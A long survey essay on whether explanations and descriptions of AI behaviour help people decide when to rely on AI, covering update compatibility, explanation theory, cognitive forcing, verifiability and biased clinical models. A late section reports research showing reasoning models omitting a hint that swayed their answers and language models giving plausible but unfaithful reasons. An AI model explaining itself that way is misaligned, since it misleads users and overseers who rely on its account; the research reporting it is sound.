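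In the worst case, an update can cost a worker most of her earnings. Suppose she has learned to reject blue squares, which make up the 20% of objects that Marvin gets wrong, and earns 3.2 cents per object. After the update, Marvin is right about all blue squares but wrong about 15% of objects, all of other kinds. If she doesn't notice, she accepts 65 right labels and 15 wrong ones in every 100, and her earnings fall to 0.2 cents per object. Her knowledge of the old version leaves her worse off than a newcomer, who would earn 1 cent by accepting everything. If the update had introduced no new errors, so that the 15% were all blue squares, she would still have earned 3.2 cents without noticing the change, and 3.4 cents once she adjusted.

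Bansal and colleagues measure this with a *compatibility score*, the share of the cases the old system got right that the new one also gets right. In the worst case above, the score is 65 out of 80, or 81%. An update can therefore look largely compatible and still eliminate nearly all the worker's gains.

Ordinary training can produce much lower compatibility scores. The researchers trained classifiers to predict reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The retrained classifiers were better on average, but their scores ranged from 40% to 76%. A simple statistical model for predicting deaths scored lowest. It became better at ranking patients by risk, but it misclassified 60% of the cases that the earlier version had classified correctly.

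To fix this, they change what training penalises. Training normally minimises a loss *L*, which is larger the more confidently the model gets an example wrong. They add a second term, which they call *dissonance*, and minimise *L* + λ*D* instead, where the developer chooses λ. *D* equals the ordinary loss on examples the old model got right and is zero on all others. If λ is 1, an error on an example the old model got right counts twice as much as the same error on one it got wrong. In tests on the three prediction tasks, compatibility could be increased somewhat with little loss of performance, but further increases reduced performance more.

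This penalty discourages new errors on every case the old model got right, whether or not anyone relied on it there. A user only needs the new model to be right in cases where the old one was right and the user trusted it. Limiting the penalty to those cases would require developers to track each user's beliefs, which is rarely practical with many users.

### Telling people where the system fails

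Developers could also tell users about the errors, and tell them again after each update, as Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) propose in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. A *behaviour description* is a short statement about how a system performs on a recognisable group of cases, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". It does not explain why the errors occur. Developers often know of such weaknesses but cannot easily remove them, because they lack suitable training data or because fixing one problem creates others.

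The researchers recruited 225 people online and gave each of them 30 items to judge in one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images, or identifying birds. Some worked alone, while others saw the output of an AI that the researchers said was 90% accurate. A third of the participants also saw behaviour descriptions. The simulated AI correctly classified 19 of the 20 ordinary items, but only 2 of 5 items in one weak group and 1 of 5 in the other. In the review task, the weak groups were very short reviews and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. Descriptions appeared only on the ten weak items.

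People who saw the descriptions did better than people working alone on reviews (by 6 to 22 percentage points, allowing for chance) and on birds (by 0 to 16). There was no significant difference on satellite images, probably because people working alone already got about 90% right. But the descriptions did not significantly improve overall performance on any of the three tasks compared with seeing only the AI's output. They may have helped, but the study, with about 25 people in each group, was too small to establish it.

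For two similar woodpeckers, the descriptions worked as the researchers had hoped. People who saw only the AI's output identified these birds less accurately than people working alone, because they followed its mistakes. People who also read that the AI tended to confuse the two species did not have this problem.

For the reviews, the descriptions did not significantly improve people's accuracy on the two groups where the AI was weak, and on average people did worse than the AI would have done by itself. Each review was either genuine or fake, so someone who knew that the AI was right only 20% of the time on some type of review could get 80% right by always choosing the opposite answer. Accepting the AI's verdict on ordinary reviews and reversing it on both weak groups would have given 26 right answers out of 30, against 22 for accepting every verdict. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that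 participants knew the AI was probably wrong but not whether to override it.

Most of the improvement on reviews came from the 20 ordinary ones, which had no description. People who had seen warnings on some reviews relied more on the AI for the rest. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that a system seems more dependable elsewhere when its errors are confined to definite groups, and in this case it was. Here too, reliance changed without a significant change in how much people said they trusted the AI. The descriptions also did not significantly change how helpful people found it or whether they said they would use it again.

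The descriptions may also save time. On the satellite images, people who saw the descriptions started out more accurate than people working alone but finished at about the same level. On reviews, however, their accuracy rose by about 0.6 percentage points per item, so it took them a while to make good use of the descriptions.

*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) suggests that warning people where an AI system fails is very different from warning them that it sometimes fails. The study also used hotel reviews, with 234 participants and an AI that was right about 8 reviews in 10, though participants did not know its accuracy. They gave their own verdict on each review, then saw the AI's verdict with the ten most influential words highlighted, and could change their minds.

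Between two sets of ten reviews, most participants did a "debugging" exercise meant to make them more critical. They examined eight more reviews, corrected highlights they thought were misleading, and judged whether the AI's verdict was right. They learned immediately whether their judgment was correct. The researchers expected the exercise to give participants a better idea of when to believe the AI.

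Afterwards, people were more sceptical of the AI but no better at telling good advice from bad. Their accuracy fell from 67% to 63%, when accepting every verdict would have given 80%. Relative AI reliance (switching to right advice) fell from 38% to 30%, and relative self-reliance (resisting wrong advice) fell slightly, from 64% to 61%.

He and colleagues attribute the decline in relative AI reliance to first impressions. It fell most, from 43% to 29%, among participants who worked through the exercise from the AI's worst cases to its best. But the order of the cases made no statistically significant difference, and the changes did not differ reliably from those in a control group that judged the same eight reviews without feedback. Part of the decline may therefore have come from tiredness or chance.

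The content of the exercise could also explain the result. The AI was wrong about four of the eight practice reviews, a much worse record than in the main task, yet participants still estimated its accuracy at around 6 in 10. More importantly, the exercise did not show people any type of review on which the AI usually failed, so it did not help them choose which verdicts to reject.

### Does it help to know how the system works?

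A list of known failures only helps people with similar cases. Someone who knows why a system fails might be able to predict or prevent new failures. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes people preventing failures this way. The study was part of an explainable AI programme run by DARPA, a US military research agency. Participants played a small battle game based on StarCraft II and could let an AI fight alongside them.

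The researchers had "poisoned" the AI so that it failed in about a third of the waves of attackers. In certain situations its soldiers stopped shooting and walked towards the enemy. One version did this whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. Participants first played alone, then with the AI, and then with the AI after studying explanations of its actions in recorded games. The explanations showed which features of the situation had led to each action and how a different situation would have changed it.

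After the explanations, participants understood the AI better, made better choices about when to use it, and scored higher. Druce and colleagues found no evidence of significant improvement before the explanations. Participants also moved their own units to lure enemies out of the bottom left quarter so that the AI would not fail, instead of merely switching it off in bad situations. This kind of intervention was impossible in Marvin's game.

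Participants needed a lot of guidance to benefit from the explanations. They had played StarCraft II for 50 to 100 hours and had firm ideas about how a computer player behaves. Some saw a few failures, declared that the "AI is terrible" and were reluctant to use it. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail that way. Many described the AI as "scared" or "overwhelmed" when it was following a simple rule, such as attacking the nearest enemy. An experimenter had to guide participants through the explanations, have them read the explanations aloud and ask what they meant. Contrasting examples of good and bad play also helped. The teaching may therefore have contributed as much to the gains as the explanations did.

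The AI's failures were also unusually easy to explain, since the researchers had written the rule themselves. In earlier work, they had failed to find a sensible explanation for the moves of an AI they had trained to play Amidar, an Atari game. That AI seemed skilful, turning away from enemies at the last moment. But its score collapsed when they removed the enemies or marked part of the board as already visited, which should have made the game no harder. It had memorised good moves for the situations it met in training, so there was no general strategy for the researchers to find.

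In the DARPA study, learning how the AI worked meant learning when it failed. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tested an explanation that covered only how a system works. They asked 48 people with little knowledge of AI writing tools to write a job cover letter in 20 minutes. Whenever participants pressed Tab, a language model suggested up to five ways to continue the text. The researchers arranged for two of every five suggestions to contain a spelling or grammar mistake.

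Half the participants first watched a four-minute video about how to use the tool, which gave them a functional mental model. The other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how the tool produced its suggestions, to give them a structural mental model. It described how a language model generates a list of likely continuations, how the software filters that list, and how the text already written affects the result. Participants did learn from the longer video. For example, 79% of those who saw it knew about the filtering, compared with 21% of the others. The researchers predicted that the longer video would lead participants to accept fewer faulty suggestions and write better letters.

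Letters from the structural group contained more errors than those from the functional group. The averages differed by about two-thirds of the typical spread between letters (effect size *d* = 0.67). People in the structural group also accepted more faulty suggestions, about three in a 300-word letter compared with two. They rated the tool as easier to use, at 4.38 out of 5 compared with 3.88 (*d* = 0.60). Ratings of the letters' relevance, flow and tone did not differ significantly.

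These results are tentative. The difference in ease of use was not significant after the researchers corrected for testing five such ratings. Two-thirds of the functional group were native English speakers, compared with 42% of the structural group, and when the researchers adjusted for this, the difference in accepted errors fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.07). In a pilot with eight people, 22% of the suggestions accepted by the functional group contained errors, against 11% for the structural group. The main study found the opposite pattern, with 15% for the functional group and 23% for the structural group.

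Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the tool may have made people trust it too much. The word "filters" may have contributed, because a viewer could easily have taken the filtering for a quality check, although it removed duplicates and blocked content, not mistakes. However, both groups disagreed that the suggestions were free of errors, and both avoided many of the faulty ones, which someone choosing at random would have picked 40% of the time. The researchers also raise the possibility that the structural group paid more attention to what the suggestions said than to how they were spelled.

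The longer video could not have helped anyone predict which suggestions were faulty, because the researchers picked these at random and added the mistakes in a separate step that the video didn't cover. People can also spot a misspelling by reading carefully, whatever they believe about language models. The study therefore shows that learning how a system works doesn't necessarily make people more vigilant, and may make them less so. It doesn't show that such knowledge is useless for predicting failures, because these failures could not be predicted from how the system works.

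Knowing how a system works should be more useful when its failures follow from its mechanism. Rismani and colleagues cite research on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front. Drivers who understood its logic were better at overriding it when it behaved unsafely than drivers who only knew how to operate it. Similarly, an officer on the Royal Majesty who knew which data the position alarm compared could have worked out that it would miss the GPS fault, without having seen the alarm fail.

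## What makes an explanation good for the person who receives it?

A correct explanation can still fail, as when some of the StarCraft II players rejected a true account of the AI's failures. Designers of explainable AI have often relied on their own idea of a good explanation instead of studying how people explain things to each other. *Explainable AI* (Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, 2017) examined 17 papers on the subject from a workshop's reading list. Only one based its method on research into human explanation, and only four evaluated their work with data on how people behave.

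In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and identified four findings that he thought most AI researchers did not know.

### What people want to know when they ask why

Explanations are *contrastive*. Someone who asks why an event happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of something else. Miller, following the philosopher Peter Lipton, calls what happened the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*. Suppose someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if they expected her to leave it shut, but useless if they expected her to turn on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either action.

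People often don't state the foil, the alternative they have in mind when they ask "why?". The listener has to infer it from context or tone of voice, which is hard for a machine. But knowing the foil makes the question easier to answer. To explain why a program labelled a picture as a beetle and not a spider, you only need to point out that the animal has six legs. A complete explanation would also have to cover the eyes, the wings and the lack of a stinger.

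Some philosophers doubt that every why-question has a foil. Van Bouwel and Weber hold that people sometimes ask about a plain fact, typically out of curiosity, and want a full causal explanation. But they agree that people tend to ask contrastive questions when something unexpected happens, which is also when users are most likely to question an AI system.

People also *select* one or two of an event's many causes when they explain it. The psychologist Denis Hilton mapped the causes in a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car accident and found over 20 events. People favour causes that distinguish the fact from the foil, are unusual, or involve somebody's intention. Faulty seals seem a better explanation of the 1986 Challenger disaster than oxygen in the atmosphere, because oxygen is present at every shuttle launch.

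Statistical generalisations do not satisfy people as explanations unless they come with a cause. Miller gives the example of a student who asks why she got only 50% in an exam. Telling her that most students got about 50% will not satisfy her. It would be better to explain why most students did badly, and better still to explain what she got wrong.

Explanations are social, so a good one depends on what the listener already knows. In one experiment, people read a police report about George, who had been charged with assault after a school fight, and then explained the assault to someone else. They chose different causes depending on whether they thought the listener already knew about George or about the fight. Irrelevant information can also mislead people. Those who learned that a student worked 31 hours a week predicted lower grades for him if they had also read irrelevant details about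 him. The effect disappeared when the researchers said they had picked the details at random, so people had apparently assumed the details mattered because they were mentioned.

### A refused loan

Suppose a bank's software scores loan applications and approves those with at least 20 points. One applicant has $4,000 in savings and owes $6,400 on a credit card with an $8,000 limit. The software gives her 8 points, and the bank refuses the loan. A full list of weighted factors would look like this:

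| Factor | Applicant | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $42,000 | +18 |
| Missed payments in the past two years | None | +12 |
| Time in current job | 6 years | +9 |
| Savings | $4,000 | +8 |
| Age of oldest account | 2 years | −6 |
| Postcode | District with many defaults | −12 |
| Share of card limit in use | 80% | −21 |
| **Total** | | **8** |

The list is accurate, but the applicant must work out for herself which entries matter. It also doesn't show how many points she would gain by changing any of them.

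Now suppose she asks, "Why did you refuse the loan rather than approve it?" The bank could reply, "You are using 80% of your card limit. If you were using 30% and nothing else were different, we would have approved it." At 30%, the software would deduct 5 points instead of 21, which would bring her total to 24. This answer is short and tells her something she can change. It also gives her a single figure to check, in case the bank has her balance wrong.

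However, the answer leaves out her postcode. Without the postcode deduction she would have scored exactly 20 and got the loan, so the bank could truthfully have named either factor, and it may prefer the less embarrassing one. *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) argues that a fair explanation must reveal any prejudicial factor that affected the person, even if another factor would account for the outcome. If the applicant had used a different foil and asked why the bank approved a colleague with identical finances who lives across town, the only possible answer would have been her postcode.

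She could also misapply the advice, because the words "everything else were the same" are easy to overlook. If she uses her $4,000 of savings to bring the card down to 30%, she gains 16 points but loses the 8 she had for savings. Her new total is 16, and the bank refuses her again.

Neither the list nor the short answer covers how often the software is wrong about people like the applicant. She may not need to know this, but a loan officer deciding whether to overrule the software would.

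### Quality, satisfaction, understanding and performance

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) separates several easily confused ways to judge whether an explanation works. *Goodness* covers qualities of the explanation itself, such as clarity and precision, which independent experts can judge without involving a user. *Satisfaction* is how far users feel that they understand, while their actual understanding depends on how good their mental model is. *Performance* is how well the person and the system do the task together.

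The bank's short answer could do well on goodness and satisfaction and badly on the other two. A credit analyst could confirm that it is clear and true, and the applicant could report that she understands the decision. But if a researcher asked her what would happen after she used her savings to pay down the card, she would probably predict approval, and her second application would fail.

Hoffman and colleagues treat the link between each of these and the next as a hypothesis, and cite evidence that even different tests of understanding can give conflicting results. In one study, people who drew better diagrams of a system were no better at predicting its behavior. In another, people ran a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or even incorrect understanding of it.

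They also developed a questionnaire to measure satisfaction with explanations, and tested it by having eight volunteers rate good and bad explanations of things like cruise control. The good ones averaged 43 points and the bad ones 30, a large difference that fell just short of statistical significance. But the bad explanations were sparse and contained errors and irrelevant details, so the test doesn't show whether people would give a low rating to an explanation that was wrong but well written.

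Few early studies could have shown what makes an explanation good for the person who receives it. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) reviewed evaluations of explainable systems with human participants and found that few examined mental models directly. None included a plainly deficient explanation for comparison.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, made that comparison. They asked 189 people to choose the best age, between 62 and 70, for hypothetical Americans to start claiming Social Security pensions. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the right answers. One group also got informative explanations from an AI agent, for example that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to increase the monthly payments. Another got *placebic* explanations, which sound like explanations but add nothing, for example that claiming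 at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run". The third group got no explanations. All three groups then did ten more cases without help.

People who had read informative explanations were off by 2.5 years on average, compared with 3.1 years for the placebic group and 2.9 for the group with no explanations. Their average error was significantly lower than the placebic group's, but not significantly lower than that of the group with no explanations (*p* = 0.07). They did earn significantly larger bonuses for accuracy than the group with no explanations. The two groups that received explanations were still about equally satisfied with the agent.

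Ratings carried some information, since people who made smaller errors tended to rate the practice section and the usefulness of the explanations more highly. But they gave these ratings after a test in which they had seen their own errors, so they may have been judging how well they had just done. The explanations also taught people about pensions rather than about where the AI was likely to fail.

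To understand a system, people may have to give up old beliefs as well as learn new information. Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021), in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, therefore want designers to find out what users already believe. For example, the loan applicant may think the bank refused her because of a payment she missed five years ago. If she hears only about her card, she may accept that and still worry about the payment. She also needs to hear that the software gave her 12 points for her recent payment record.

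### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often think they understand a mechanism better than they do. Rozenblit and Keil named this the *illusion of explanatory depth* in 2002. Their participants thought they knew how things like bicycles and zippers worked, but became less confident when they had to explain them in detail.

Explanations of AI can produce the same illusion. In 2021, Chromik and colleagues showed people explanations of an AI system's decisions. According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), an essay on using chatbots for personal advice, participants felt they understood the system but were bad at predicting what it would do in new cases. Shymanski and colleagues add that participants rated their understanding lower after being tested on such predictions. Beginners may be especially vulnerable. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*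 (2024), a survey of experiments, cites a study in which people new to AI benefited less from explanations than experts did but were more likely to be satisfied without good reason.

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied how such misunderstandings arise by interviewing nine people about software that scores applications for a higher credit-card limit. Participants generally understood what the explanations showed, but when they needed information that an explanation did not contain, they often invented an answer without realising it. For instance, some saw a curve of how an applicant's score would change with one factor and took its shape as evidence of how important that factor was.

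Giving participants more explanations, through a dashboard or a chatbot, did not reliably correct these mistakes. In a follow-up experiment with 316 people, a chatbot pointed out what the current explanation could not show and then supplied one that could. This made people better at recognising conclusions that the explanation did not support.

Making explanations easier to read may not help with this problem. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) compared four types of explanation. With the types they found easiest, people understood the stated content well but the unstated content poorly.

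A more promising remedy is to have people explain the system themselves. Mueller and colleagues recommend this in their 2019 review because it exposes gaps in people's knowledge. They describe a 1987 experiment in which people used a computer's advice to work out which factory was polluting a river. Those who explained the advice aloud did better than those who talked aloud but had received no explanations. That comparison can't separate the benefit of explaining from the benefit of receiving an explanation. Still, asking users to explain or predict what a system will do at least gives them a chance to notice when they don't understand it.

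### Convincing but false explanations

The qualities people like in each other's explanations, such as simplicity, can also make a false explanation convincing. In experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, participants read about a patient whose symptoms could come from one disease or from several at once. They tended to choose the single disease even when the figures showed that the combination was more likely, and switched only when it was much more likely. Developers who choose explanations by how much people like them will therefore sometimes choose a false explanation because it is simpler than the true one.

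Miller suggests that if an explanation is meant to generate trust, a less likely but more convincing one may be better. That may suit a developer who wants people to use a product, but it doesn't suit a user who needs to know when to reject the product's output.

Miller's framework does contain an answer to this, though. He notes that the explainer who wants trust and the user who wants to understand have different goals, and he treats truth as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation. He also adopts the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation, which forbid saying what one believes to be false. He distinguishes an explanation from a *justification*, which shows why a decision is good without necessarily describing how the system reached it.

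An explanation also has to leave out some causes, because people can't use a complete list. Contrastive explanations have the advantage of being easy to test. The bank's answer implies that changing one number would have changed the decision, and anyone with access to the software can enter 30% to check.

This reply only partly succeeds, because anything the listener considers likely meets Miller's condition of truth, including falsehoods the listener already believes. He also recommends giving AI systems a separate model for explaining their decisions, and accepts that it may only approximate how they decide. Where the two differ, users will get a clear but inaccurate account of what the system did.

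A true explanation can also mislead by leaving something out, as in the postcode example. Miller describes a study in which Kulesza and colleagues varied the accuracy and completeness of a music recommender's explanations. People formed the best mental models when the explanations were both accurate and complete, although these took more effort to use. Completeness mattered more than accuracy, which counts against using Miller's findings as a reason to give users only one or two causes.

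Miller's findings are most useful for deciding which true things to tell someone and how to tell them. They can't show whether an explanation accurately describes the system.

### Explanations written by language models

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish between an explanation's *plausibility*, or how convincing people find it, and its *faithfulness*, or whether it describes what actually produced the output. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) adopts this distinction.

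Language models can easily write plausible explanations that are not faithful. They learn from vast amounts of text in which people explain things, and developers train them further to give answers that people rate highly. When a user asks a model why it gave an answer, it generates new text that fits the conversation but may not match the calculations behind the original answer. If a language model had assessed the loan application and refused it because of the postcode, it might still cite the card balance, since people usually give that kind of reason for refusing a loan.

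Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This looks more trustworthy because the reasoning can influence the answer, but it can also leave out something that influenced the answer. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint led the model to switch to the suggested answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it didn't mention the hint, so it was not leaving the hint out to save space.

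These figures measure how often two models from early 2025 left out one known influence, not how often the rest of their reasoning was wrong. Written reasoning may be more faithful on tasks that a model cannot do without writing out the steps. But the researchers could detect the omissions only because they asked each question both ways. An ordinary user sees one version, so they have no comparable way to tell that something is missing.

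*Irresponsible Counselors* argues that chatbots are especially likely to create an illusion of understanding. They can present a personal problem as a neat chain of reasons and consequences, with examples close to the user's life. The user may then feel that the matter is clear and not look for a second opinion. This is the essay's argument, not an experimental result.

*The Illusion of Competence* provides some experimental support from a system that answered questions about pictures. The researchers sometimes gave the system pictures in black and white, so it had no colour information, and tested whether written explanations helped people notice its limits. The explanations did not help, and they generally made people think the system was more competent, regardless of how well it performed.

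## Do explanations help people tell right AI advice from wrong?

An explanation should make people accept right advice more often and wrong advice less often. If it makes them accept both more often, it has increased their trust without helping them tell right advice from wrong.

An explanation can raise people's overall accuracy without helping them tell right advice from wrong. Suppose people are choosing between two options, and an explanation makes them accept both right and wrong advice 10 percentage points more often. If the AI is right 85% of the time, their accuracy rises by 7 points (8.5 − 1.5). If the AI is right half the time, their accuracy stays the same.

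Many early successes of explainable AI could have come from people simply agreeing with the AI more often. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) lists studies in which people did better with explained advice than alone, and in all of them the AI alone would have done better still. In one study, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were 51% accurate alone and 75% accurate with explained advice. The AI was 87% accurate, so agreeing with it more often would have raised people's scores.

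### A test with evenly matched people and AI

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Participants classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was right about 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions. In pilot studies, people working alone got 87% of the beer reviews, 85% of the book reviews and 67% of the questions right. On the reviews, participants earned a bonus for accuracy above 90%, which they could not reach by copying the AI.

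Some participants worked alone. Others saw the AI's recommendation with a confidence score, and the rest saw an explanation as well. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that counted most towards the AI's verdict, or highlighted words for both verdicts in different colours. An "adaptive" version showed both sides only when the AI was less confident than usual. One of the researchers also picked out convincing phrases by hand, in case the automatic highlights were poor. For the law-school questions, the researchers condensed explanations from a preparation book and wrote arguments for the wrong answers that sounded just as confident. Each task had about 100 people per condition.

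AI advice shown with a confidence score improved people's accuracy on all three tasks. On the beer reviews, people with this advice were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for people working alone and 84% for the AI. Adding explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy any further. People who also saw the words behind the AI's verdict scored 88% on the beer reviews. On these reviews and the law-school questions, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

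The book reviews were an exception. Explaining the AI's verdict improved participants' accuracy by about 5% on the reviews the AI got wrong. Most people working alone judged those reviews correctly, so participants may have seen the AI make obvious mistakes and become warier of it.

The confidence scores were already very informative. The AI made eight errors on each set of 50 reviews, seven of them among the 25 reviews on which it was less confident. Suppose someone accepts the other 25 verdicts, of which 24 are right, and judges the low-confidence beer reviews with the 82% accuracy of people working alone. They would get 44.5 out of 50 right, or 89%, the same accuracy as participants who saw confidence scores. The low-confidence reviews may have been harder for people too, but the calculation shows that explanations could add little.

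Showing arguments for both verdicts made people agree less with the AI when its confidence was low, but it didn't raise their overall accuracy, perhaps because people can doubt a recommendation without knowing the right answer. Participants still liked the explanations. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the hand-picked adaptive highlights called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only confidence scores.

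Later work has found similar results with other kinds of explanation. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations based on features of the case, on similar examples, and on both. None improved any form of reliance compared with advice given without an explanation.

### Making people think first

One possible reason is that people barely read explanations. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested ways to make people think harder. They borrowed the idea of *cognitive forcing*, which means arranging a task so that people have to think about it before they can go along with a suggestion.

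The analysis covered 199 participants, who looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and was right about 75% of the meals. In the ordinary versions, participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In the forcing versions, they had to click to see them, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds.

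When the AI singled out the wrong ingredient, people who were shown its advice right away chose that ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people in the forcing versions. The share who identified the right ingredient was 8% with immediate advice and 27% with forcing. People who did the same meals without any AI got 49% right, so even with forcing, people did much worse with wrong advice than with none.

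Over all the meals, people identified the right ingredient about as often with forcing (57%) as without it (56%), compared with 42% for people who had no AI. These averages imply that forcing reduced accuracy from about 72% to 67% on the meals where the AI was right, which offset the gain on the meals where it was wrong. Whether forcing is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

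Most people missed a clue in the explanations. The AI made mistakes when it failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and each explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised. If the plate had rice on it but the list didn't, anyone who compared the two could have seen what had gone wrong. But every version with AI advice included an explanation, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people would have done better or worse without one.

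People's ratings were a poor guide to which design helped them most. Those who said they trusted the AI more were more likely to accept a wrong ingredient it suggested, but no more likely to accept a right one. Participants also rated the ordinary versions as less complex than the forcing ones.

### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, think people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain from getting it right, and doubt that over-reliance is an unavoidable bias. In many earlier studies, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, if an AI explains its calorie estimate for a meal by giving a figure for each ingredient, a person checking it has to estimate every ingredient themselves.

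As an example with invented numbers, suppose a person earns 10 cents for a correct answer to a maze and would give up 4 cents to avoid the effort of solving it. An AI suggests an answer and draws a path as its explanation. The person can copy the answer, ignore it and solve the maze, or check the path and solve the maze only if the path is wrong. Assume they always find the right answer if they solve the maze or check the path.

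| Situation | Copy the AI | Solve the maze | Check the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right 80% of the time, checking costs 4 cents | **8.0** | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| AI right 80% of the time, checking costs 0.5 cents | 8.0 | 6.0 | **8.7** |
| AI right 95% of the time, checking costs 0.5 cents | **9.5** | 6.0 | 9.3 |
| AI right 80% of the time, checking costs 4 cents, reward of 40 cents | 32.0 | **36.0** | 35.2 |

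A person will check the AI's path through the maze if checking is easy, but if it is as hard as solving the maze, the explanation is useless and they will copy the AI. Checking is better than copying when (1 − *p*)(*R* − *s*) is greater than *k*, where *p* is the probability that the AI is right, *R* is the reward, *s* is the effort of solving and *k* is the effort of checking. A larger reward makes checking more attractive, and a more accurate AI makes it less so. At 95% accuracy, even an easy check isn't worth the effort, so the person will accept the rare mistakes.

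An explanation also adds little when the task is easy. If solving the maze takes only 1 cent's worth of effort, the person nets 9 cents by solving it and has no reason to copy the AI.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the theory in five maze experiments with 731 participants. On easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without explanations. On harder mazes, explanations reduced over-reliance without any cognitive forcing, and explanations that were easier to follow reduced it more. Over-reliance also fell when a right answer paid more. In the last experiment, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations when the mazes were harder or the explanations simpler.

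People can use explanations to avoid wrong answers when the explanations save them enough work. But mazes are an unusually good case, because people can see whether a path reaches the exit or runs into a wall.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Fok and Weld had both worked on the beer-review experiment.

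They compare the maze to NP-complete problems, mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check. For example, it can take a very long time to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each connection. An AI can do the slow search and leave the person to check the answer. This can help even if the AI is less accurate than the person, because the person has to solve only the cases where the AI's answer fails the check.

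Some answers are harder to verify than others, even within one task. A drawn path can prove that a maze has a way out. If the path runs through a wall, the person knows the path is wrong, but not whether the maze has a way out.

Most explanations in the research do not allow this kind of check. Highlighting the words that led an AI to call a hotel review fake shows what influenced the AI, but not whether the review is fake. Similarly, the refused loan applicant could check whether the software would have approved her with a lower card balance, but that would not show whether she was likely to repay. By contrast, if an AI answers a factual question and cites a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can check the answer itself.

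Fok and Weld conclude that faithfulness hardly matters for decisions of this kind, because a correct path is equally useful whether or not it reflects how the AI found it. They accept that faithful explanations may help developers find faults in a system and predict whether it will work on new cases. Faithful explanations might help users in a similar way, since bad reasoning is a reason to doubt an answer even if it doesn't prove the answer wrong.

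### Can explanations expose a faulty model?

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians tell right AI advice from wrong. Their randomised study included 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. They judged two cases without AI and six with an AI's predictions. For three of those six, the researchers used models they had deliberately trained to be biased.

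About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap, an image showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. The University of Michigan's article *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model, which gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or older. The model's heatmaps highlighted signs of low bone density, which reflects age, not pneumonia, so a clinician who understood them would have had good reason to ignore the prediction.

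Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased models did much more harm than the standard ones did good, and the heatmaps did not reliably reduce that harm. The heatmaps recovered an estimated 2.3 points, but the confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. They may therefore have helped modestly, but they are unlikely to have undone most of the harm.

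Jabbour attributes the problem to how much clinicians have to understand. A bright patch over the bones helps them only if they realise that the model is using the bones to estimate the patient's age. They also have to look for such faults while busy with the diagnosis.

Heatmaps may add little even when nobody has tampered with the model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

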